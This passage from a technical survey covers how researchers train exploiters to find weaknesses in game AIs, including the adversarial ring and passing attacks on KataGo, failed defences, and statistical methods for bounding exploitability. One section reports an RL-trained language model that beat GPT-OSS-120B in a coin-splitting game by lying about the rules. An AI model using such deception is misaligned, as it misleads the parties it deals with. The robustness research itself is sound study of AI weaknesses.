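Training can correct part of the error. The network learns the value of a position from games against the real target, so it can learn that a trap fails against the target even if it works against the stand-in. But this corrects the search only where it uses the network's values. Within the tree, the search still uses the stand-in's replies.

### The Go experiment

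Timbers and colleagues used ISMCTS-BR to compare two versions of AlphaZero in Go. One learned to value positions from the final result of the game, as in the original AlphaZero. The other, called TD25, learned partly from its own estimate 25 moves later. Both used 800 simulations per move, but the exploiter planned against them using their networks without search. Go has no hidden information, so this substitution affected only the replies the exploiter predicted.

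The standard version usually lost to TD25 in direct play, but the exploiters won only about 20% of their games against the standard version, compared with 40% against TD25.

However, neither exploiter gave a useful lower bound on exploitability. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, an exploiter that wins 20% of its games averages −0.6, and one that wins 40% averages −0.2. An exact copy of either target would have done better, winning half its games and averaging 0.

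Timbers and colleagues got a much better result by training the exploiter on a curriculum. The exploiter first played against AlphaZero limited to one simulation per move. They kept the trained network and raised AlphaZero's search to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 simulations. At the end of the curriculum, the exploiter won around 90% of its games, or 0.8 points per game on average. AlphaZero was hardly less exploitable than this in the earlier runs, but those exploiters failed to find its weaknesses.

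The curriculum probably helped because the exploiter could win games from the start and learn from them. Also, AlphaZero with one simulation plays much like its network alone, which is how the exploiter modeled it when planning. By the time the target's search made that model inaccurate, the exploiter had already found positions that the network misjudged. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and the extra stages may also have given the exploiter more training in total.

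The first results came from largely untuned exploiters. According to the preprint, the runs against AlphaZero took too much compute to allow a search over settings, so they used the published AlphaZero settings. Apart from bug fixes, the reported results are from the first run of each experiment. Researchers with enough compute for only a few runs against a search-based target should probably use them to train with a curriculum.

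### Exploiters trained against language models

Researchers can train exploiters against language models in the same way, using the payoff of a game or negotiation as the reward. For example, in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort.

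The two models played Trust-and-Split, a game about dividing ten coins. In each round, each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both request coins at the same time. If they request more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests.

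The players do best overall if they reveal their hands honestly and give all ten coins to the player who values them more. Each then averages 50 points per round. If both always ask for all ten, they get five each and average only 27.5.

Piche and colleagues trained the exploiter with a version of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for language models. They ran several games from the same random seed, so the hands were the same in each, and compared each game's result with the average of the others. Differences in results then came from what the players said and did rather than from luck in the deal. To save memory, they trained only a small set of added weights.

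The exploiter did badly at first, but began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after about 50 training steps. Averaged over three runs, its reward rose while the target's fell. One method was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors and the target held rock, it claimed that scissors beats rock, and therefore that it valued the coins more and the target should ask for fewer. The target accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano showed a similar pattern. Both targets used low reasoning effort, and the results may not hold for the same models at higher effort, since the amount of reasoning is part of the policy.

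Piche and colleagues then trained exploiters against a language model that had learned through another method, Advantage Alignment, to cooperate and to punish greedy opponents. These exploiters couldn't gain an advantage and learned to cooperate instead.

The second target may still be exploitable in the strict sense, because the payoffs don't sum to zero and the exploiters maximised their own reward rather than minimising the target's. This kind of target earned 26.2 points per round against greedy opponents, compared with 41.6 against a copy of itself. The greedy opponents earned only 30.0 themselves, so an exploiter maximising its own payoff had good reason to cooperate, but an opponent trying to lower the target's payoff would not.

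Other recent work uses reinforcement learning to train negotiators but doesn't measure how exploitable a particular target is. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained model with 30 billion parameters extracted more than twice the surplus of much larger models, including GPT-5.4. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu (2026) trained a seller that also outperformed leading models and coped with buyers it had not encountered in training. These agents learned to bargain well with many counterparties, and an exploiter trained against just one might win considerably more from it.

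Very simple games don't require reinforcement learning. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests language models in matching pennies, where two players each choose between two options and one wants the choices to match while the other wants them to differ. Here the prizes are unequal, so the best mixture isn't always half and half. For each prompt, the study uses half of a model's replies to choose the opponent's action, then measures that action's payoff against the other half. The table shows the opponent's gain as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff. The last column gives 95% confidence bounds on the gain of an ideal opponent that knows the model's exact probabilities.

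| Model | Gain without a randomiser | Gain with a randomiser | Ideal opponent, with a randomiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 | 13.7 | 8.7 to 18.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | −1.5 | 0 to 14.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 | 11.1 | 6.3 to 16.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 | 3.7 | 0 to 18.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 | 3.9 | 0 to 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 | 6.6 | 0 to 15.5 |

Every model was clearly exploitable without a randomiser, and giving it one removed most of the opponent's gain. The fitted opponent won nothing extra from Claude Haiku 5.5 with a randomiser, but an ideal opponent might still gain up to 14.3%. This analysis was defined after the replies had been read, so the figures would be more convincing if a new experiment confirmed them.

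### How training goes wrong

The most basic failure is that the exploiter never wins. In a game with only wins and losses, every action then looks equally bad, so the exploiter has nothing to learn from and its learning curve stays flat at −1. Timbers and colleagues think this is why their exploiter failed against the stronger versions of AlphaZero in chess. A curriculum, an earlier checkpoint of the target or a better starting network can give the exploiter its first wins.

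Training may stop too soon even after an exploiter has begun to learn. An exploiter that averages less than zero over both seats is doing worse than a copy of the target would. The exploiters that won 20% and 40% of their Go games are examples. Such a result is a reason to continue or change the training, and shouldn't count as evidence that the target is strong.

An exploiter can also settle on one line of play before it finds a better one. Narrow play can still be optimal, since a best response need not randomise, and in Go a single line that always wins can't be improved. In poker, though, an exploiter might learn to win many small pots with early bluffs and never discover that waiting would win larger ones. Typical signs of settling too early are that the exploiter's winnings have stopped growing while its games all follow much the same course, and that separate runs settle on different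 lines with different winnings. More random exploration and several runs from different starting weights can both help.

The easiest way to spot errors from a stand-in is to compare the search's predictions with actual results. If the search regularly predicts higher winnings than the exploiter gets, the stand-in is probably giving the wrong replies or the wrong range. Researchers can check this directly by collecting positions from real games and comparing the stand-in's action probabilities with the target's. If the probabilities differ most in positions where the exploiter loses, a more accurate stand-in is likely to be worth the extra effort.

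Some failures are programming errors. To check for these before a large run, researchers can test the exploiter against trivial policies whose exploitability they already know, such as always calling. Timbers and colleagues found this particularly helpful while developing ISMCTS-BR because it let them check the method in games of very different sizes.

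## Exploiters trained against the Go program KataGo

Researchers have studied KataGo's weaknesses more thoroughly than those of any other superhuman game program. Wang and colleagues chose it in 2022 because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was the strongest publicly available Go program, and even without search it played about as well as a top-100 European player. They trained two exploiters that usually beat it, although both lose to human amateurs. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defenses against such exploiters in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The KataGo networks in the two studies date from June 2022 to May 2024, and KataGo has changed since then.

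### How the exploiters learned

Like KataGo, Wang and colleagues' exploiters combine a network with tree search. They trained only against frozen copies of KataGo, and they learned only from their own moves because training on KataGo's moves would have taught them to imitate it.

Wang and colleagues tried three ways of predicting KataGo's replies during the exploiter's search. The first, which needs the least computation, takes each reply from KataGo's network alone, like the stand-in used against AlphaZero. The second is slightly more accurate and averages the network's output over rotations and reflections of the board, which KataGo does by default. The third is the most accurate and runs KataGo's whole search for every simulated reply, which multiplies the exploiter's computation by the size of that search.

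Both exploiters therefore trained with the version that needed the least compute. The full simulation later helped the first exploiter against a target with a small search. It gave the final version of the second exploiter no advantage in the tests Wang and colleagues had enough compute to run, where KataGo searched up to 128 positions. The second exploiter did best when it searched between 128 and 600 positions per move. Searching more didn't help and may have hurt.

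The exploiters started from random weights, partly because they had no access to KataGo's. Wang and colleagues also hoped that a random start would lead to unusual strategies rather than another strong Go player. The exploiter would lose almost every game at first, but it could still learn from these losses because KataGo's training method also teaches the network to predict details such as who will own each point on the board.

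The curriculum began with an old checkpoint of KataGo and moved to a stronger target whenever the exploiter's win rate passed a set threshold. The targets were successively later checkpoints and, for the second exploiter, the newest checkpoint with search increasing to 131,072 positions per move.

### A passing trick

The first exploiter won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It claimed a small corner and left a few stones scattered in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the exploiter passed too. As in the scoring exploit against AlphaZero, the automatic count gave the exploiter the win, because the scattered stones prevented KataGo from scoring that area.

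This exploiter took 20 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of the computing time used to train KataGo. To block it, Wang and colleagues added a rule that KataGo could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside permanently safe territory. The exploiter then lost all 1,000 test games. The rule did little harm to KataGo's normal play, since the modified version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search.

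They then repeated the training against the modified KataGo, and the new exploiter found a different weakness. This exploiter also beat the original KataGo, so the weakness was already there, but the passing trick was much quicker to learn. Blocking a known exploit and searching again is a useful way to check for others.

### The trapped ring

In Go, adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The second exploiter, which Wang and colleagues call the cyclic adversary, leads KataGo to build a large ring around a small group of the exploiter's stones. The exploiter surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but plays elsewhere until it is too late.

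For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before KataGo loses the ring, when no reply can save the ring.

The table shows the exploiter's win rates when it searched 600 positions per move.

| KataGo's search, positions per move | KataGo version | Exploiter's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | With the passing rule | 100% | 1,048 |
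| None | Original | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | With the passing rule | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | Original | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | Original | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | Original | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. More search reduced the exploiter's win rate but did not remove the weakness. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so searching even more is not a practical defence. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each and could be off by more than ten percentage points.

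If the exploiter plays both colours equally often, a win rate of 97.3% means KataGo's exploitability at that level of search is at least about 0.95 out of 1. The exploiter otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it. Since KataGo beats human professionals, the exploiter must be winning by using a specific flaw in KataGo.

A win rate below 50% gives no useful lower bound on exploitability, but it can still reveal such a flaw, because a player this weak would normally win almost no games.

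### Why KataGo misjudges rings

KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that its network learned a faulty way of counting liberties. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, his theory is that the method works on groups that branch like a tree but fails on groups that form a loop. For example, the network might pass a count from stone to stone and, on a loop, count the same liberties more than once.

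Rings are also rare in self-play games, so training gave the network little incentive to learn how to handle them. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes another rule of thumb that fails on rings. To survive, a group usually needs two "eyes", which are enclosed empty points that the opponent can't fill. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by looking at the points diagonal to it, but in a ring, two eyes that look false may keep the whole group alive. Wu says that people can usually learn this exception from a few examples, while a neural network needs many, and that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake by default.

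Two other superhuman Go programs also have this weakness. Without further training, the cyclic exploiter won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low partly because the exploiter's search modeled KataGo's replies, and these programs often played different moves.

Human players could adapt the strategy better than the exploiter could. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang's team, studied the exploiter's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions per move. Other players later used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

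The transfer results therefore greatly understated how exploitable the other programs were. The exploiter built for KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, so a researcher who ran only that test could easily have missed a weakness that a human can use.

### KataGo's first defence

In December 2022, Wu's team changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games began from positions where an opponent was already carrying out the ring strategy. The original cyclic exploiter became steadily less effective. Against a network from May 2023, it lost all 50 test games even though KataGo searched only 32 positions per move.

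Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter against networks with this defence for another 1,155 GPU-days, about half as much as its original training. Its win rate recovered to 47% over 400 games when the May 2023 network searched 4,096 positions per move, and to 17.5% over 40 games when it searched 100,000. The exploiter still trapped rings, but in a slightly different way.

The zero therefore showed only that KataGo had learned to handle the old exploiter's particular rings, not that it had learned to judge rings in general.

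### The defences that Tseng and colleagues tested

Tseng and colleagues tested this kind of training on later KataGo networks and also tested two defences of their own. They trained the new exploiters with Wang and colleagues' method, usually starting from an earlier exploiter to save time. The table shows how often exploiters won, followed by the number of positions the target searched per move. A dash means there is no separate figure.

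| Defence | Earlier exploiter | Newly trained exploiters |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 0% at 32 | 47% at 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | – | 91% at 512; 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | – | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds against new exploiters | Under 5% at 256 | 81% and 91% at 512; 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
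| Transformer network | 2.5% at 512 | 78% at 65,536 |

Each defence worked well against an exploiter made before it but failed against at least one made afterwards. The percentages understate this contrast, because the earlier exploiters faced targets that searched less, which should have made them easier to beat.

By December 2023, KataGo had trained on ring positions for a year, and the share of games starting from them had risen to a few tenths of a percent. One new exploiter still won 65% of its games by trapping rings when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. Another exploited a different weakness and won 91% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions, well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play.

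This "gift" exploiter gets KataGo to give up two stones unnecessarily. KataGo would normally recapture one stone immediately, but the superko rule forbids that here because it would repeat an earlier board position. Without the recapture, one of the exploiter's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a map of the moves that superko forbids. The gift strategy worked less well when KataGo searched more. Tseng and colleagues had started this exploiter from an early checkpoint that did not yet trap rings, to encourage it to explore, and the result shows that an exploiter's starting point can affect what it finds.

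In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new exploiters to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues responded with another exploiter, which beat the May 2024 network by making it build larger, more oblong rings. This exploiter won 75% of its games at 4,096 positions and 56% at 65,536.

**Repeated attack and defence.** For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo to beat the latest exploiter and training the exploiter to beat the improved KataGo. When KataGo was training, it played 18% of its games against the exploiter and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at normal play. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the exploiters it had trained against, except when it used very little search.

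The final exploiter in the series was new to KataGo and won 59% of its games at 4,096 positions. Tseng and colleagues also trained two exploiters without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. These won 81% and 91% of their games at 512 positions. All three exploiters won by trapping rings, although they arranged the stones differently. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but KataGo did not generalise from one arrangement to the next.

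The final exploiter in the series won 59% of its games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions, while one of the separate exploiters won only 4% against the same target. The 4% result alone would have made KataGo look fairly safe at this level of search. The exploiters from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, but the final exploiter beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the earlier exploiters had got stuck during training, not that those versions were especially robust.

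The repeated training also seems to have weakened KataGo's normal play. When each program searched 4,096 positions per move, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the defended version.

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mainly combined information from neighbouring points. To test whether this design caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players when it searched 32,768 positions, and it won two of three games against professionals.

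The original cyclic exploiter won 2.5% of its games against this transformer-based program when the program searched 512 positions per move. After further training, an exploiter won 78%, even though the program searched 65,536. The vulnerability therefore can't be due only to convolutional networks, although a much deeper transformer might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent that exposes its errors in judging rings of stones.

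### What the old exploiters could not measure

A defence can make an old exploiter's lower bound much looser without making the target much less exploitable. An exploiter trained against an earlier version may depend on exact replies that the new version no longer gives. Its failure against the new version is therefore only weak evidence of safety, particularly if the new version trained on that exploiter's games.

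To compare a program before and after a defence, researchers should therefore train a new exploiter against the defended version, with about as much effort as went into the original exploiter. Starting from the old exploiter often reduces the training needed, but researchers should also try other starting points, because the old one may only relearn a variation of its strategy and miss a different kind of exploit, such as the gift exploit.

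The exploiter's training settings may also need to change with the policy it attacks. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), which studies learned attackers in reinforcement learning tasks other than Go, trained six defended agents and tested them against attackers with 432 combinations of settings. The combinations that worked best against one defence often failed against others. The paper therefore recommends tuning the attacker to each defence and testing a wide range of settings.

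The defences still increased the compute exploiters needed for each gain in win rate, especially when the target used a lot of search. The original exploiter had won 97.3% of its games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 positions, while the best new one won 75% against the May 2024 network. The difference probably reflects some real improvement, but it doesn't show how much, because a better exploiter might win more than 75%.

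Tseng and colleagues also use a standard based on human play. A program fails if a reasonably skilled person, taking over at the right moments, could consistently avoid its game-losing mistakes. All the defended programs failed. Against the ring strategies, an amateur could capture the small group inside the ring, and against the gift strategy, they could refuse to give up the two stones.

### Where matters stand in 2026

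KataGo's update log lists a new, larger type of network in May 2024 and a still larger and stronger one in April 2026, which the project began using to generate training games. AI Sensei, an online service for analysing Go games, reports that KataGo has since released a transformer network. The service says this network misreads complicated fights less often, but reports no tests against exploiters. The vision transformer that lost to the ring strategy came from a separate, much smaller project, so its loss doesn't show how robust KataGo's own transformer is.

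In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, mainly because the developers added more examples to its training. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Capturing races can involve several groups, different kinds of liberties and many sizes of eye, so the developers can't add an example of every combination. He expects the network to still fail on some large rings.

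Wu's account fits the earlier experiments, in which KataGo learned to handle familiar rings but failed on new arrangements. However, correct judgements on known positions don't show how KataGo would do against an exploiter that could search for new ones. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a new exploiter against KataGo's current networks. The 75% and 56% win rates from 2024 apply to an older network.

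## Measuring what the exploiter wins

An exploiter's expected winnings are a lower bound on the target's exploitability, and researchers usually estimate them by playing a match. They freeze the exploiter, switch off any random exploration, and have it play new games against the target, half from each seat. They then report its average winnings with a confidence interval.

If the exploiter kept learning during the match, its policy would change from game to game, and the average result would not belong to any single policy that could be rerun. The exploiter should play equal numbers of games from each seat because results can differ greatly between seats. A poker policy that always folds loses twice as much from the big blind as from the small blind, so testing it from only one seat would overestimate or underestimate its average loss by a third.

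The games also have to differ. If two Go programs each always play the same move in a given position, 1,000 games from an empty board are only two distinct games, one for each colour, repeated 500 times. Playing each once gives the exploiter's winnings exactly.

### How many games are enough

If the games are independent and the exploiter's winnings have a standard deviation of $s$, the 95% confidence interval after $n$ games is

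$$\bar{x} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average. For example, LBR's 4,020 ± 115 mBB/h against the 2016 Slumbot came from 50,000 deals, each played from both seats. Treating these as 100,000 independent hands gives $s = 115 \times \sqrt{100{,}000} / 1.96$, or about 18.6 big blinds a hand. Narrowing the interval to ±50 would take $(115/50)^2 \approx 5.3$ times as many hands, or about 530,000.

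Li and colleagues report that LBR lost 335.82 mBB/h to their program, but they give no confidence interval, so the figure is hard to interpret. If their 40,000 hands varied as much as the ones against Slumbot, the interval would be about ±180 mBB/h, or roughly 156 to 516 mBB/h.

Comparing two exploiters requires an interval for the difference between their winnings. For example, CDBR's lead of 386 mBB/h over LBR against the newer Slumbot has a margin of error of $\sqrt{137^2 + 150^2} \approx 203$ mBB/h.

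The formula can fail in a short match if large losses are rare. Suppose an exploiter usually wins small pots but loses its whole stack of 200 big blinds once in 2,000 hands. Those losses lower its average winnings by 100 mBB/h, but a test of 1,000 hands has a 61% chance of containing none of them, which would make both the average and the interval misleading.

It also fails when the exploiter never wins, because the measured standard deviation is zero and so is the width of the interval. Researchers can instead find the win rate $p$ at which a run of losses that long would have only a 5% chance. For 300 straight losses,

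$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 1%. The exploiter's true win rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence. A good approximation for $n$ straight losses is $3/n$. The original cyclic exploiter lost all 50 games against KataGo's May 2023 network, which caps its win rate at about 6%.

### What the interval does not cover

The interval describes one exploiter's winnings, and playing more games doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how much a better exploiter could win. For example, the version of LBR with 56 bet sizes in every round won 763 ± 84 mBB/h from the 2016 Slumbot. Ten million more hands would have made this figure very precise, but it would have stayed near 763, less than a fifth of what another version won.

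The test therefore shows, with 97.5% confidence, that Slumbot's exploitability is at least 679, the bottom of the 763 ± 84 interval. It would be wrong to report that interval as an estimate of the exploitability itself. Similarly, the 6% cap on the cyclic exploiter does not limit how exploitable the network is, since a newly trained exploiter later won 47% of its games against the same network.

Differences between training runs are a separate source of uncertainty. If five runs with different random seeds produce exploiters of very different strength, a comparison of two targets based on one run each may mostly reflect luck in training. Researchers then need several runs per target and an interval that includes the variation between runs. One good exploiter is enough for a lower bound on a single target's exploitability, but choosing the best of several by their measured winnings can bias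 the estimate upward.

### Testing the best exploiter again

Suppose researchers train 20 exploiters, each of which would win exactly 50% of its games in the long run, and test each on 400 games. The standard error of each measured win rate is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 400} = 2.5$ percentage points. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed results is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best exploiter's measured win rate will be about 54.7%. There is also roughly a 40% chance that at least one of the 20 will have a 95% interval entirely above 50%. The researchers would then appear to have found a weakness, even though none of their exploiters does better than break even.

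The remedy is to choose the best exploiter from the first test, then measure it on new games and report only the second result. In this example, the second test would average 50%. The same remedy applies when choosing the best checkpoint from a training run or the best settings for LBR. In Liar's Poker, Dewey and colleagues averaged the last ten tests of each exploiter to avoid picking a result that was high by luck.

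Selection matters less when the intervals are narrow compared with the winnings. Lisý and Bowling tried five settings against Slumbot, and the standard error of each result was below 60 mBB/h. Even if all five settings had been equally good, taking the highest result would have overstated the winnings by no more than about 70 mBB/h on average, which is small compared with the measured 4,020 mBB/h.

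### Reducing the effect of luck

Duplicate poker is one of several ways to narrow the interval without playing more hands. The players play a set of deals, then swap seats and play the same deals again. If the exploiter gets two aces the first time, the target gets them the second time, so much of the luck cancels out. The expected result doesn't change, because each hand on its own is still a fair deal. The two results from each deal are related, so the interval should be calculated from the average of each pair. The exploiter must also keep no memory of the first playing of a deal, since that would reveal the target's cards in the second.

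A second method averages over all the hands the target could hold. The exploiter can't see the target's cards, so it would have played the same way against any hand that led to the same actions. Suppose both players check to the end with 10 chips in the pot, and the exploiter's hand beats 40% of the target's range. Counting chips records either 10 or 0, depending on the target's hand. The averaging method records 4 every time. Both methods have the same mean because the exploiter would win the 10 chips in 40% of such hands.

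Lisý and Bowling used both methods against the competition programs and found that together they made the intervals about 20% narrower. Without them, the same precision would have taken about 56% more hands. The standard deviation of 18.6 big blinds calculated above already includes this reduction.

### AIVAT

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, also remove much of the luck in the players' random choices. Their method needs a value function $u$, which estimates how much a player will win after each possible deal or action. Whenever chance or a player with a known policy acts, AIVAT adds a correction to the result:

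$$\sum_a p(a)\,u(a) - u(a^*).$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability of each outcome and $a^*$ is the one that occurred. The correction is the average estimate before the choice minus the estimate after it, so it lowers the measured result after good luck and raises it after bad luck.

Suppose the exploiter bets, and the target folds 75% of the time and calls 25%. The value function estimates that the exploiter wins 4 chips after a fold and loses 8 after a call, for an average of $0.75 \times 4 - 0.25 \times 8 = 1$. The correction is $1 - 4 = -3$ after a fold and $1 + 8 = 9$ after a call. The correction averages zero because $0.75 \times (-3) + 0.25 \times 9 = 0$.

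This remains true if the estimates are wrong. If the exploiter actually loses only 6 chips on average after a call, its average is $0.75 \times 4 - 0.25 \times 6 = 1.5$. With the corrections, it scores 1 after a fold and 3 on average after a call, which again gives $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 3 = 1.5$. Bad estimates make AIVAT less effective, but they don't change the mean.

The full method also averages over the private hands that a player with a known policy could hold. In a million hands of no-limit hold'em between two copies of a program, it reduced the standard deviation from 26.0 chips to 8.1. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the method needs about 90% fewer hands.

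In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) had an even better value function, the one their program uses to choose its moves. DeepStack beat professional players over 44,852 hands by 492 ± 220 mBB/h measured by counting chips, and by 486 ± 40 measured with AIVAT. Chip counting would have needed about 30 times as many hands to be that precise. In one match of 3,000 hands, DeepStack lost chips, at −87 ± 753, but the AIVAT estimate of its expected winnings was 411 ± 138.

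The savings may be smaller for an exploiter, because its games can differ greatly from those the value function was built for. Burch and colleagues tested this in Leduc poker with a value function taken from equilibrium play. When both players used that equilibrium, knowing one player's policy cut the standard deviation from 3.51 chips to 0.006. When the opponent called or raised at random, the standard deviation fell only from 5.76 to 1.44. If the exploiter has its own value network, trained on games against this target, using that may be better.

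The value function must be fixed before anyone sees the test games, because the corrections average zero only if it doesn't depend on how those games turned out. Kim and Sandholm (2026) demonstrate the problem in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, using 10,000 published hands between the six-player poker program Pluribus and human professionals. When they tuned the value function to minimize the variance on those hands, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 mBB/h, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. By tuning it separately for each claim, they also got p-values below $10^{-60}$ both for the claim that every player had won and for the claim that every player had lost.

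Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands where the value function is uncertain. This reduced the standard error from 99 to 75 mBB/h, so the same precision would take 43% fewer hands. But their value function had little training data, and without the weights it did worse than counting chips, which had a standard error of 88 mBB/h. Compared with counting chips, the weighted estimate needs about 27% fewer hands. The weights can also bias the average if they are related to the results. Kim and Sandholm estimated a bias of only 3 mBB/h, but an upward bias could make a lower bound invalid, so an unweighted estimate is safer as the main result.

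### When the target's probabilities can only be sampled

If the target program returns only a randomly chosen action, LBR has to estimate the action probabilities by querying it repeatedly, then query it again for its actual move.

Suppose the target could hold any of 100 equally likely hands and calls half the time with each, so a call reveals nothing about its cards. LBR queries the target once for each hand and gets "call" for about 50 of them. If the target's real move reuses the answer for its real hand, that hand is always among the 50 after a call. LBR would then raise that hand's probability from 1% to about 2%, using information that no legal exploiter could have.

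With a new query, the real hand is among the 50 only half the time, so its estimated probability still averages 1%. LBR may choose worse actions because the estimates are noisy, but it remains a legal exploiter.

Lisý and Bowling used ten queries per decision against a program that doesn't merge hands but has to translate unfamiliar bets. LBR won 1,981 ± 224 mBB/h when the program translated bets at random and 2,403 ± 87 when the translation was fixed. Random translation may have made the program less exploitable, but some of the difference could come from LBR's noisier estimates. The interval for random translation is wider because the program was slow to query, so they played fewer hands.

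Estimated probabilities can't safely replace exact ones in the averaging methods. LBR chooses the action that looks best against its estimated range, so scoring that action against the same estimates would tend to overstate its winnings. Counting the chips it actually wins is safer.

### What to report

Other researchers can interpret and check a lower bound only if they know how it was obtained. A report should state:

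- **Target:** the exact version, including any search settings and whether its memory is wiped between games.
- **Rules:** the payoffs, scoring rules and units, and whether the figure is exploitability or NashConv.
- **Access:** whether the exploiter could use the target's action probabilities, sample its moves or only play against it.
- **Method:** the search or learning algorithm, the actions the exploiter could take and any stand-in it used for the target.
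- **Settings tried:** all of them, including those that won nothing. Moravčík and colleagues, for example, list which actions LBR could use in each betting round and its result with each set.
- **Seeds:** the number of training runs and how the researchers chose the exploiter they report.
- **Budget:** the amount of training and the computation allowed per move.
- **Games:** the number from each seat, whether they were played after the exploiter was chosen, and any variance reduction, including where the value function came from.
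- **Interval:** the confidence level, and whether it covers variation between games or also between training runs.

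## How much compute the search needs and when to stop

Computing a lower bound on exploitability can take anywhere from a few microseconds on one computer to thousands of GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Before they begin, researchers can predict much of the compute they will need. Deciding when to stop is harder, because an exploiter stops improving both when it has found the best response and when it has got stuck.

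### What searches have cost

The preprint of *Approximate Exploitability* compares an exact and a learned best response in Leduc poker. The exact calculation took 30 microseconds for a tabulated policy. The learned exploiter, ISMCTS-BR, took 150 seconds, or 5 million times as long, even in a highly optimised program. Timbers and colleagues see no strong argument for using the learned version when the exact one is feasible.

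The table puts these figures beside those for larger games. TPUs are Google's chips for running neural networks.

| Method | Game | Hardware and year | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Leduc poker | 2020 | 30 microseconds | *Approximate Exploitability*, preprint |
| Exact | Five games with up to 27.3 million information states | One machine, 2025 | 11 to 47 seconds | Rudolph and colleagues |
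| Exact | Limit hold'em | 72 processors, 2011 | Just over a day (76 processor-days) | Johanson and colleagues |
| LBR with 56 bet sizes | No-limit hold'em | 2016 | Up to 8 hours per 1,000 hands | Lisý and Bowling |
| ISMCTS-BR | Leduc poker | 2020 | 150 seconds | *Approximate Exploitability*, preprint |
| ISMCTS-BR | Chess and Go | 68 TPUs, 2020 | One day | *Approximate Exploitability*, preprint |
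| ISMCTS-BR | Various games | About 128 TPUv4 and 4 TPUv2 chips, 2022 | 100,000 learning steps per experiment | *Approximate Exploitability* |
| Passing exploiter | Go, against KataGo | GPUs, 2022 | 20 GPU-days | Wang and colleagues |
| Cyclic exploiter | Go, against KataGo | GPUs, 2022 | About 2,300 GPU-days | Wang and colleagues |

Hardware and targets differ too much to support comparisons finer than orders of magnitude, but finding a best response usually takes much less compute than producing a strong policy. Cepheus, the program that essentially solved limit hold'em in 2015, took over 900 CPU-years, according to Lisý and Bowling. That is more than 4,000 times the compute needed for one exact best response in the same game. Johanson and colleagues evaluated over three dozen policies in a total of ten CPU-years.

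The two KataGo exploiters used similar training methods, but finding the ring strategy took over a hundred times as much compute as finding the passing trick. That was roughly a seventh of the compute used to train KataGo, so a budget based on the passing trick would have been far too small to find the ring strategy.

CDBR, the depth-limited search, needs no new training for each target, but it has to solve part of the game at each stage of a hand.

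### Working out the cost of local best response

The cost of LBR depends mainly on how many times it queries the target. For each bet size it considers, LBR needs the probability that the target would fold each possible hand. With $n$ bet sizes and 1,326 hands, that makes $1{,}326n$ queries. One more query gives the move that the target actually plays. An ordinary game needs only that last query, so LBR takes at most

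$$1{,}326n + 1$$

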